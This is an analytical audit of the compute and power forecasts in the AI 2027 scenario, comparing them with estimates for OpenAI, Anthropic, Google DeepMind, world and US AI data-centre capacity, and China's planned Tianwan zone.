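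The leading companies have also stayed closer together than the scenario predicted. In its review of the 2025 predictions, the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. An auditor should therefore check OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately.

xAI and Meta, the other two large American developers, were probably smaller than OpenAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI used 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, less than half of OpenAI's total. Meta owned more hardware than OpenAI rented, but much of it ran recommendation systems for Facebook and Instagram.

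### OpenAI in 2025

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, gives the company's yearly power totals as 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar linked these figures to OpenAI's ability to serve customers, which suggests that they count running capacity and exclude contracts for later years. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Epoch AI labels them as year-end values and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate.

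Epoch AI reads these gigawatts as IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes power that way and partly because this agrees better with a separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending. The scenario's figure of 2 GW for OpenBrain was close on either reading. OpenAI had about 2.5 GW of facility power if Epoch AI is right, which is 24% more than OpenBrain, and 5% less than OpenBrain if the gigawatts were already facility power.

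The total probably excludes the computing power that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI estimates that including it would add around 25%, or 50% at most. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the hardware, so leaving it out makes the comparison with OpenBrain fairer.

The scenario was less accurate about hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, whereas the scenario gave OpenBrain 2.5 million, 47% more. The scenario assumed 800 W per H100e, but OpenAI's hardware needed about 1,450 W if the 1.9 GW is IT power. The two errors largely cancelled out, so the power figure was close to correct.

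Dean's supplement gave 1.6 million H100e, only slightly below Epoch AI's estimate, but the resulting 1.2 GW was about half of OpenAI's likely facility power.

Epoch AI calculated the 1.7 million from OpenAI's power, so the two figures are not independent. OpenAI's spending provides a partial check. Media reports put its 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion, and dividing this by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar number of chips. Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers more tentative than its usual data. Dean was among the people who gave feedback on those estimates.

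### Anthropic

The most cited power figures for Anthropic come from a competitor, OpenAI, which sent them to its investors in an April 2026 memo. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reported that the memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW for 2025, 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027.

OpenAI was arguing that its lead was growing, so it had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic. Yet its figure of 1.4 GW may be too high. That is 74% of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW, although Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. The difference may partly be because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, as Epoch AI suggests. Anthropic also relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheap but less energy-efficient than Nvidia's newer ones, so each dollar may pay for more megawatts.

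Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, well above the memo's range. The memo was partly out of date within weeks, because in May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon also aimed to bring 1 GW of Trainium capacity online during 2026.

Adding these deals to the 2025 total of 1.4 GW gives a rough figure of about 3.2 GW of IT power. Amazon's target adds 1 GW, Colossus 1 adds 0.34 GW, and Colossus 2 adds 0.4 GW if its three listed users share it equally. This leaves out any growth in what Anthropic rents from Google, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave, so 4 GW is possible. Reaching 5 or 6 GW would take another 2 or 3 GW from those suppliers in one year.

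Google's largest contribution comes too late to close that gap. The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic's expanded agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom covers about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027.

### Google

Google owns more AI hardware than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were running if chips take three months to install. Google's total is not a fair comparison with OpenBrain's, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for search, advertising and video recommendations. Dean planned to treat the AI work of a company like Google as a separate firm in his cost and revenue projections. For the power comparison, that firm would be Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

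DeepMind's share is hard to isolate because Google divides its computing between its cloud business and everything else, and DeepMind's work falls in both. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and it expected slightly more than half in 2026. The cloud half includes chips rented to outside companies, such as Anthropic, and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the recommendation systems.

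Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's total. That would be just under 2 million H100e, a little more than OpenAI had. If Google's chips needed as much power per H100e as OpenAI's, DeepMind would have had about 2.2 GW of IT power. But Google designs most of its own chips, and their power needs differ from those of OpenAI's chips, so this estimate doesn't show which company had more power.

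Epoch AI's site data list DeepMind as a user at nine Google sites with 1.6 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 and 2.3 GW by late August 2026. Google's other businesses may use the same buildings, so the increase of almost 50% is more useful than either total. Applying that increase to 2.2 GW would give DeepMind a little over 3 GW for late 2026. This estimate is too uncertain to decide a test on its own, but it gives no sign that DeepMind is far ahead of the other two.

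### Contracted capacity

OpenAI has published several figures much larger than 1.9 GW, but almost all of them describe future capacity. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company restated its commitment to "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. It announced in late April that it had already passed this milestone, with more than 3 GW added in 90 days.

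The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported this as reaching a goal of 10 GW of "AI compute capacity in the United States", which a reader could easily take to mean running capacity. The article's next lines mention that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. OpenAI's last published total for running capacity was 1.9 GW, and in April Oracle had reported only 200 MW in operation at Abilene.

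The following table separates the different kinds of figures. It includes OpenAI's six-year contract with the cloud company TensorWave, which Dina (2026) reported in November in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

| Developer | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Running capacity |
| OpenAI | Early April 2026 | Over 8 GW | Capacity it had "identified" |
| OpenAI | Late April 2026 | Over 10 GW | Capacity it had secured in the United States |
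| OpenAI | August 2026 | 10 GW | One campus leased from SB Energy |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | 457 MW | AMD chips contracted from TensorWave |
| OpenAI | For 2030 | 30 GW | Company plan |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1.4 GW | Running capacity, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Anthropic | From 2027 | About 3.5 GW | Agreement with Google and Broadcom |

These figures should not be added together. The 30 GW plan probably includes most of the other OpenAI entries, and a contract for chips can overlap with a lease for the building that will house them.

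Some planned capacity is also delayed or dropped. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron reported that roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation.

Sources can give different dates for the same forecast. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, which would mean by April 2027. Epoch AI gives the forecast as 2027, which could mean as late as December. An auditor who used Quartz's wording could conclude that OpenAI had missed its forecast up to eight months before the deadline implied by Epoch AI's wording.

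### Adding up the sites each developer uses

An auditor can make a second estimate by adding up the power of the sites each developer uses. The next table does this with Epoch AI's site data, updated with the later estimates for Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. All figures are IT power.

| User | Sites | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Stargate Abilene | 206 MW | 824 MW |
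| OpenAI alone | Microsoft's Project Osmium | 190 MW | 190 MW |
| OpenAI alone | CoreWeave sites (four, then seven) | 204 MW | 679 MW |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Goodyear, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin | 523 MW | 1,207 MW |
| Anthropic alone | New Carlisle | 626 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Anthropic alone | Other Amazon sites (two, then three) | 331 MW | 620 MW |
| Anthropic alone | Lake Mariner | None | 210 MW |
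| Anthropic alone | Colossus 1 | None | 340 MW |
| Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | None for Anthropic | 1,246 MW |

The dataset lists each site's current user even in rows for earlier dates, so it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in 2024 and 2025, when xAI was using it. Including that site would raise Anthropic's total for the end of 2025 from 0.96 to 1.3 GW, and this error would make the dataset appear to confirm the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo.

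The lowest total for a developer excludes sites with several users, the highest includes all of those sites' capacity, and a middle estimate divides their capacity equally among the users.

| Treatment of shared sites | OpenAI, end of 2025 | OpenAI, December 2026 | Anthropic, end of 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 0.96 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Split equally | 0.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 0.96 GW | 2.6 GW |
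| Count in full | 1.1 GW | 2.9 GW | 0.96 GW | 3.5 GW |

A stricter count would lower the first row for 2026. OpenAI's total would fall to 1.5 GW if we included only the 618 MW that Oracle has confirmed at Abilene. Anthropic's would fall to 1.9 GW if we counted 910 MW at New Carlisle and 42 MW at Lake Mariner. The larger figure for Lake Mariner was a projection for the end of October.

These totals are all too low, because the dataset misses many smaller sites and does not name every tenant. It does not list Anthropic as a user of any Google or Microsoft site, although both companies supply Anthropic. It also does not list OpenAI as a user of any Amazon site, and it names no user for three Amazon and Microsoft sites with a combined 335 MW.

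With an equal split, the listed sites account for 45% of the 1.9 GW OpenAI reported for 2025. If they still accounted for 45% in December 2026, OpenAI would have 5.1 GW of IT power. However, the share has probably risen, because more of the new capacity is at very large campuses, which Epoch AI is unlikely to miss. At 60%, OpenAI would have 3.8 GW.

The listed sites account for 68% of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 GW. Colossus doesn't need to be scaled up for missing sites, since both of its sites are in the dataset. Scaling up only Anthropic's other sites gives 2.7 GW, and adding Colossus 1 and a third of Colossus 2 brings the total to 3.5 GW. This agrees with the range in OpenAI's memo and is close to the 3.2 GW calculated from Anthropic's deals. The forecasts of 5 to 6 GW now look too high.

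### OpenAI at the end of 2026

OpenAI has not updated its total in the same form. In August, Friar (2026) named ten of the company's suppliers in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* but gave no figure in gigawatts. The estimate for 2026 therefore has to combine indirect evidence.

One way to estimate OpenAI's power capacity is from its spending on compute. OpenAI spent $16 billion in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If growth was steady, capacity averaged 1.25 GW, and each gigawatt cost $12.8 billion a year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the same price, this would pay for an average of 3.9 GW, or about 5.9 GW by the end of the year if growth is again steady. But Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips have risen by about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for each gigawatt,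 it would finish the year with 4.1 GW.

| Method | IT power | Facility power at a PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sites only, shared sites split equally | 2.3 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Listed sites, scaled up for missing ones | 3.8 to 5.1 GW | 5.0 to 6.6 GW |
| Spending | 4.1 to 5.9 GW | 5.3 to 7.7 GW |
| Third-party forecasts cited in May 2026 | 5 to 6 GW | 6.5 to 7.8 GW |

The forecasts in the last row date from May, so they do not account for later delays. Large campuses have recently run about four months behind their projected dates. For a company whose power triples each year, a four-month delay at all its new sites would reduce 5 to 6 GW to between 3.5 and 4.2 GW. Not every site will be late, and some of OpenAI's suppliers are filling existing buildings.

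A reasonable estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2026 is 4 to 5 GW of IT power, or 5.2 to 6.5 GW of facility power. OpenAI has therefore probably passed 4 GW, the lower figure for OpenBrain and roughly what the supplement's hardware would need. The 6 GW in the scenario's metrics box is slightly above the middle of the facility range, so OpenAI is slightly less likely than not to reach it. A new total from OpenAI, like the one Friar published last January, would make most of this reasoning unnecessary.

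OpenAI is still the best match for OpenBrain, because Anthropic's 3.5 GW of IT power is equivalent to about 4.6 GW for whole facilities, which is below the estimate for OpenAI. The difference between the two companies is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. If shared sites are split equally, Anthropic has more capacity than OpenAI in the listed sites, so its lower ranking depends on how much of OpenAI's capacity is missing from the dataset.

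OpenAI probably has less hardware than forecast. Abilene and Colossus 2 need 810 to 850 W of IT power for each H100e. If everything OpenAI added in 2026 needed a similar amount, 4 to 5 GW would run about 4.2 to 5.4 million H100e. The supplement forecasts about 6 million for the leading company.

### The authors' own grading

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 by pace. A score of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The project averaged the scores within each category, such as compute, and then combined the categories. The result ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the project based its overall figure of roughly 65% on that range.

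Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Compute has much more weight in this version, so the higher result fits the project's conclusion that compute was mostly on pace.

OpenAI's power supports that verdict, but its hardware supports it against only one of the two forecasts. The supplement starts the leading company at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and the scenario puts it at 2.5 million a year later. Growing at a constant percentage rate, the company would pass 1.7 million, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, after about nine months. OpenAI took the full year, so it moved at 77% of the scenario's pace. The same calculation with the supplement's forecast of 1.56 million gives 107%.

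Spending shows a similar split between the forecast and the scenario. Dean projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, which is what OpenAI reportedly spent, and $40 billion in 2026, less than the $50 billion Brockman expected. The scenario's note on late 2025 puts OpenBrain's total spending by then at $100 billion. OpenAI rents most of its hardware, so the closest equivalent is what it cost to build the capacity it uses. At Abilene's estimated cost of about $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power, 1.9 GW would have cost about $72 billion, which is less than the scenario's figure.

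The main problem with the project's grading, for an audit of power, is that it combines gigawatts, chips and dollars in a single verdict on compute. For 2025, the scenario was about right on gigawatts, too high on chips and probably too high on dollars. Graders should score the three separately for the 2026 predictions, because OpenAI could reach 6 GW with a million fewer H100e than the supplement expected.

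## Check the world and United States totals

The supplement puts the world's AI data centres at 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW at the end of 2026. The scenario's metrics box gives 38 GW for 2026. All three figures are for peak facility power. An auditor can test them by counting AI chips and multiplying by the power each one needs, or by starting from AI servers' annual electricity use. Both methods give higher totals than the supplement forecast, even though its chip count was nearly right.

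### Chips sold by the end of 2025

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides AI chip revenue among the models, then divides each model's share by an average price. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom, which supplies its chips, and how much each chip costs. For Amazon, it starts from the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that two campuses built for Anthropic had in January 2026, and assumes that these are around half of all Trainium2 chips.

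The Amazon estimate is the least certain, but it has little effect on the world total. Its plausible range of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips equals 1.3 to 2 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were running by then. Dean's forecast of 18 million falls between these two figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a gap of 2 million is too small to count as an error.

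The next table compares Dean's yearly production with the sum of Epoch AI's records for each type of chip. The 2025 sales figure is the 20 million total minus earlier sales.

| Period | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2M H100e | 1.3M |
| 2024 | 5M | About 5M |
| 2025 | 11M | About 13M |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18M | 20M sold, about 16M running |

The 2023 estimate leaves out Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI tracks only from 2024. The records for Nvidia alone add up to 1.1 million H100e in 2023, close to Dean's 1.2 million. Dean also assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while the records list fewer than 0.3 million for 2022 and nothing earlier. He probably started with too much old hardware and added too little in 2025, and these errors largely cancelled out.

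Epoch AI counts H100e by speed on 8-bit numbers instead of total processing performance, but for most chips the results are the same. Epoch AI and Dean differ more on which chips to include. Dean's minimum score is about a quarter of an H100's. Strictly applied, it excludes Google's TPU v5e, which counts as 0.2 H100e, and the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, which counts as 0.15. Epoch AI lists about 2.3 million TPU v5e chips and 1 million H20s sold by the end of 2024. Together they equal only 0.6 million H100e, but they would need about 2.2 GW of facility power.

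### From chips to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by the chip's rated power, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. The chips alone therefore account for about 12 GW.

The multiplier of 2.5 comes from a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 racks, so it may not suit older chips or other makers' hardware. *AI Chip Sales* puts a whole data centre's power draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would give 24 GW. The table below uses both values.

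| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Chip power × 2 | Chip power × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power for all chips sold | 15 GW | 24 GW | 30 GW |
| Facility power for chips running | No separate figure | 19 GW | 24 GW |
| Facility power per H100e | 830 W | 1,200 W | 1,500 W |

Counting only the running chips gives a fairer comparison, because chips in a warehouse use no electricity. The running chips would need 19 to 24 GW at peak, which is 28% to 60% more than the forecast.

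Dean's error in power per chip is much larger than his error in the number of chips, so the two do not cancel out. His power per H100e was too low by about a third to almost a half. His number of chips was slightly low if all chips sold are counted, which adds to the total error, and slightly high if only running chips are counted, which offsets a small part of it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older total of over 15 million H100e and over 10 GW. That power figure covers only the chips, not servers or cooling, so comparing 10 GW with Dean's 15 GW would make his forecast look 50% too high when it was too low.

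### Extending the chip count to the end of 2026

The estimate for 2026 has to rely on growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grew at that rate from 13 million H100e in 2025, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026, raising the total from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 53 million. A separate Epoch AI analysis in November found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would reach 52 million by the end of 2026.

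With steady growth, about 11 million of the 2026 chips would be sold in the last quarter. If these are not yet installed, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of the year. Dean forecast 40 million.

Google's sales fit this estimate. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. The estimate for worldwide sales that quarter is about 9 million H100e, so Google's share would be 22%. That share is plausible, since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total.

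The hardware added in 2026 is mostly from the generation that Dean expected. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no sales of its newer Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. The power measured at Colossus 2 is therefore a reasonable estimate, at about 970 W per H100e for an efficient site and 1,190 W for a site with a peak PUE of 1.4. Chips from other makers may need more or less power.

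| Hardware running at the end of 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16M H100e from before 2026 | 19 GW | 24 GW |
| 26M H100e added in 2026 | 25 GW | 31 GW |
| World total | 44 GW | 55 GW |

This is well above both 29 and 38 GW. Changing either of two assumptions could lower it. If sales in 2026 only doubled, about 38 million H100e would be running and need 41 to 50 GW. If chips took six months to install instead of three, 33 million would be running and need 35 to 43 GW. The supplement's 29 GW is too low in every case, but the box's 38 GW is within the range for a six-month installation delay.

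Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* compares the world's AI power in mid-2026 with New York State's peak demand, about 31 GW. The method used here gives 29 to 36 GW for the same time. Ostrovsky writes for Epoch AI, so this is mainly a check on the arithmetic.

In late November, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's dataset had 19.6 GW of facility power and an estimated 46% of the world's deployed computing capacity. If the remaining 54% needs as much power per H100e, the world total would be 43 GW. The 90% interval for the 46% estimate gives a range of 25 to 65 GW.

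### Starting from electricity use

In June 2026, the research firm Gartner published estimates of the electricity used by "AI-optimised" servers. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports them as 95 TWh for 2025 and 175 TWh for 2026. The 2026 figure was a forecast made about halfway through the year. Dividing by the hours in a year gives average server power of 10.8 GW for 2025 and 20.0 GW for 2026.

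These numbers can't be compared directly with 15 and 29 GW, because they leave out cooling, cover a whole year and are averages. The next table corrects for each difference.

| Step | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average server power over the year | 10.8 GW | 20.0 GW |
| Average server power at the end of the year | 14.7 GW | 24.3 GW |
| Average facility power at a PUE of 1.3 | 19.1 GW | 31.5 GW |
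| Peak facility power at a load factor of 70% | 27 GW | 45 GW |
| Range for the peak | 22 to 34 GW | 36 to 57 GW |

The year-end correction is necessary because AI power is growing so fast. A yearly average describes roughly the middle of the year, so the table estimates each year-end value as the geometric mean of the figures for the two years it separates. The end-of-2026 estimate therefore uses Gartner's figure of 258 TWh for 2027. Without the correction, the calculation would give 37 GW for 2026, which would seem to confirm the scenario's 38 GW but applies to the middle of the year.

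The low end of the range combines a PUE of 1.2 with a load factor of 80%, and the high end combines 1.4 with 60%. Gartner's figures for 2026 suggest more cooling than either PUE implies. Gartner puts AI servers at 175 TWh, conventional servers at around 195 TWh and cooling at 195 TWh, for a total of 565 TWh across all data centres, which is 1.53 times the energy used by servers. Those data centres include many older buildings, so the ratio is probably too high for new AI sites.

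The load factor is the weakest part of the calculation. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) assumes 70%, the middle of Epoch AI's range of 60% to 80%. For all data centres in 2026, Gartner gives a peak of 132 GW and annual consumption of 565 TWh, which is an average of 64 GW, so its implied load factor is 49%. Applying this to AI would raise the estimate for the end of 2026 from 45 to 64 GW. But Gartner's figure covers data centres of every kind, and many keep a lot of spare capacity.

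The energy estimate also helps to narrow the chip estimate. AI facilities drew an average of about 19 GW at the end of 2025 by this calculation. The low chip estimate also puts their peak at 19 GW, which would mean they ran at full power all the time. The high estimate of 24 GW implies a load factor of about 80%, which is more realistic.

| Peak facility power for AI worldwide | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
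|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 15 GW | 29 GW |
| Scenario's metrics box | No figure | 38 GW |
| Estimate from chips | 19 to 24 GW | 44 to 55 GW |
| Estimate from energy | 22 to 34 GW | 36 to 57 GW |

About 24 GW for the end of 2025 and 45 GW for the end of 2026 would fit both methods. The supplement's figures are 38% and 36% below these values. The box's 38 GW is 16% below the 45 GW value but still within the range calculated from energy.

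The supplement's 29 GW fits its own chip count better, but the box's 38 GW is closer to what real hardware would draw. The box's figure works out to 950 W per H100e, compared with 1,050 to 1,310 W in the chip estimate. The closer match is probably accidental, since the box's world total seems to come from an overestimate of OpenBrain's hardware.

The two methods may share some errors. Forecasting the energy used by AI servers requires an estimate of how many there are, so Gartner may rely on some of the same company reports as Epoch AI.

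### Different definitions of AI power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Gartner's total for that year is 447 TWh, 8% lower. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reported that use by "AI-focused data centres" grew by 50%.

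The growth rates give an upper limit for AI-focused data centres. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI-focused data centres accounted for the whole increase, their growth rate implies that their use rose from 140 to 210 TWh. The actual 2025 figure should be lower, unless use in other data centres fell. With a PUE of 1.3, Gartner's 95 TWh for AI servers becomes 124 TWh for whole facilities, well below the 210 TWh limit.

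A growth rate of 50% looks low for a year in which the stock of AI chips roughly tripled. Part of the difference is timing, because chips installed in November use little electricity before the end of the year. New chips also do more work per watt. The rest may come from differences in what each organisation counts.

| Source | What it counts | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chips above a minimum performance | Peak power of the whole facility |
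| Epoch AI | AI chips from five designers | Power of the whole facility if every chip runs at full load |
| Gartner | AI-optimised servers | Energy over a year, without cooling |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres | Energy over a year, for whole data centres |

An AI-focused data centre also contains ordinary servers and storage, and many AI chips are in data centres that mainly do other work. A company that fills half of an old building with AI servers adds to Gartner's AI total but may add nothing to the IEA's. Like Dean's world total, these categories include hardware used to recommend videos and choose advertisements, as well as hardware for chatbots and for developing advanced AI.

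Epoch AI's category is the closest match for testing the scenario because it also starts from chips. Gartner's is the next best, and the IEA's figures are most useful as a limit on the others.

### AI power inside the United States

According to a note in the scenario, AI's power draw in the United States rises by over 5 GW during 2025. Goldman Sachs reports that the country added 8.5 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds that year, so the note is correct if AI accounts for at least 59% of the new capacity. It probably does, because Tom's Hardware reports that demand from non-AI data centres in the United States has grown only marginally.

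For 2026, the scenario's metrics box gives 33 GW for AI in the United States, while the supplement's world total and American share imply 25 GW. Goldman Sachs puts the power demand of all American data centres at 31 GW in 2025 and 41 GW in 2026. It calculates demand as 70% of capacity, so its 41 GW is closer to an average, while the scenario's figure is a peak. The 33 GW is therefore better compared with the matching capacity of about 59 GW, of which it is 56%. Comparing it with the 41 GW would leave only 8 GW for everything except AI.

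The 59 GW figure is itself a forecast from May 2026. Developers had added 2.2 GW in the first quarter, and Goldman Sachs expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year after allowing for delays. If developers kept to their first-quarter pace, capacity would reach only 53 GW.

By Gartner's figures, AI accounts for a third of American data-centre electricity in 2026, or 68 of 204 TWh. The share is more useful than the totals, which look too low. The IEA attributes 187 TWh to the United States in 2024, 45% of the world's 415 TWh. Goldman Sachs' capacity figures imply about 200 TWh for the same year. Gartner's 204 TWh would mean almost no growth between 2024 and 2026, although developers added 8.5 GW in 2025.

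The following table compares three ways to estimate AI's peak power in the United States.

| Method | End of 2026 |
|---|---|
| One third of all data-centre capacity | 20 GW |
| World total of 45 GW, with 45% to 71% in the United States | 20 to 32 GW |
| All capacity added since 2023, plus AI's capacity before then | At most about 33 GW |

In the second row, 45% is the American share of all data-centre electricity in 2024. AI is probably more concentrated in the United States than other computing, so the American share of AI electricity should be higher. The 71% is the share of the world's AI compute that five American companies owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad, but other companies also own AI data centres in the United States.

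The third row adds the 29 GW of new capacity from 2024 to 2026 to the 4 GW or so that AI had at the end of 2023, based on the supplement. This total is an upper limit because it counts every new data centre as an AI data centre. AI capacity could exceed it only if companies put AI servers into older buildings, or if AI started with more than 4 GW.

A range of 20 to 30 GW is therefore reasonable, with the supplement's 25 GW in the middle. The 33 GW in the box is probably too high. The supplement's estimate is good because two errors offset each other. Its world total was too low, and its American share of 87% was too high for power used inside the country. If AI uses 25 GW in the United States and 45 GW worldwide, the American share is 56%.

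### Shares of capacity and shares of electricity

The scenario compares AI's power with the generating capacity of the United States. For 2026, AI's 33 GW is 2.5% of a forecast 1.34 TW. For December 2027, its 50 GW is 3.7% of 1.35 TW. Both capacity forecasts start from 1.28 TW in early 2025.

An auditor should check this base against the annual count of power plants from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. The count has to use one definition throughout. Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's rating, while net summer capacity is what a plant can supply in hot weather, which is usually less. Totals also differ in whether they include small rooftop solar systems.

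Goldman Sachs equates 31 GW with 4.1% of peak summer demand in 2025, which puts that peak at about 756 GW, or 59% of 1.28 TW. A grid needs much more capacity than its peak demand, because some plants are always under repair and solar and wind farms often produce less than their maximum. The 1.28 TW figure is therefore plausible, but this rough check does not confirm it. An error in the capacity figure would also have little effect on AI's share, which would rise from 2.5% to 2.6% if capacity in 2026 were 1.25 TW instead of 1.34 TW.

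The choice between capacity and electricity use matters much more. Suppose the United States uses about 4,200 TWh of electricity a year, a round number that an auditor should replace with the EIA's latest total. That is an average of 480 GW, so power plants as a group produce about 36% of what they could if all 1.34 TW of capacity ran at full output all year. A data centre with a load factor of 70% runs at almost twice that rate, so its share of electricity use is almost twice its share of capacity.

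| AI's share in the United States | 33 GW in 2026 | 50 GW in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 2.5% | 3.7%, given as 3.5% |
| Peak summer demand, at a load factor of 70% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Electricity used, at a load factor of 70% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Electricity used, at load factors of 60% to 80% | 4.1% to 5.5% | 6.3% to 8.3% |

The 2027 shares of electricity use would be slightly lower if total use grew before then. If the forecast's 3.5% of American "energy" meant electricity, the figure should have been about twice as high.

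The same calculation gives 3.7% of electricity use for the more likely 25 GW at the end of 2026. Ostrovsky puts AI at "only a few percent" of American electricity use in mid-2026, which fits this estimate but is too vague to rule out 33 GW.

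## Check the Chinese zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

The Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) is the only site in AI 2027 with its own power figures. It draws 2 GW at one point in the story and 4 GW at another, and the Tianwan plant generates enough electricity for either. But no report by early December 2026 shows a data centre of that size there, and the scenario probably underestimates how much power Chinese hardware would need.

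### The zone's hardware and power in the scenario

In the story, the zone has enough power in mid-2026 for the world's largest centralised cluster, but not yet enough chips to fill it. AI Futures Project says one or two American companies would still have bigger clusters spread over several sites. The next table shows how the zone then grows. The national totals for 2027 are the zone's hardware divided by its share of the national total.

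| Date | China's total | Zone's share | Zone's hardware | Zone's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3M H100e | No figure | No figure | Enough for the largest single cluster |
| February 2027 | 5M H100e (implied) | 40% | 2M H100e | 2 GW |
| August 2027 | 8.3M H100e (implied) | 60% | 5M H100e | 4 GW |

The total for mid-2026 fits Dean's compute supplement. The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's compute at that point, so 3 million H100e imply a world stock of 25 million. The supplement's year-end figures imply about 27 million.

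The February figures also fit, with a small gap. China's stock doubles every year in the scenario, so 3 million H100e in mid-2026 would grow to about 4.6 million by February, close to the implied 5 million. To reach 5 million, China would have to add 2 million H100e after mid-2026. In the scenario, 80% to 90% of new chips go to the zone, or 1.6 to 1.8 million H100e, so the operators would also have to move some older chips there.

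The August figure of 5 million H100e looks too high. At the same growth rate, China would have about 6.5 million H100e in total. The scenario's main text puts China's share of the world's compute that month at 10%, which is about 7 million of the roughly 70 million H100e in Dean's forecast. A 60% share of either total is about 4 million H100e.

The power figures also don't fit Dean's estimate of Chinese chips. Between February and August, the zone gains 3 million H100e and 2 GW, or about 670 W per added H100e. That is slightly below his world figure of 700 W for 2026 hardware. Yet he puts Chinese chips around three years behind Nvidia's, and his figure for 2024 hardware is 1,000 W. At 1,000 W per H100e, the added hardware would need 3 GW, and the zone would draw 5 GW in August.

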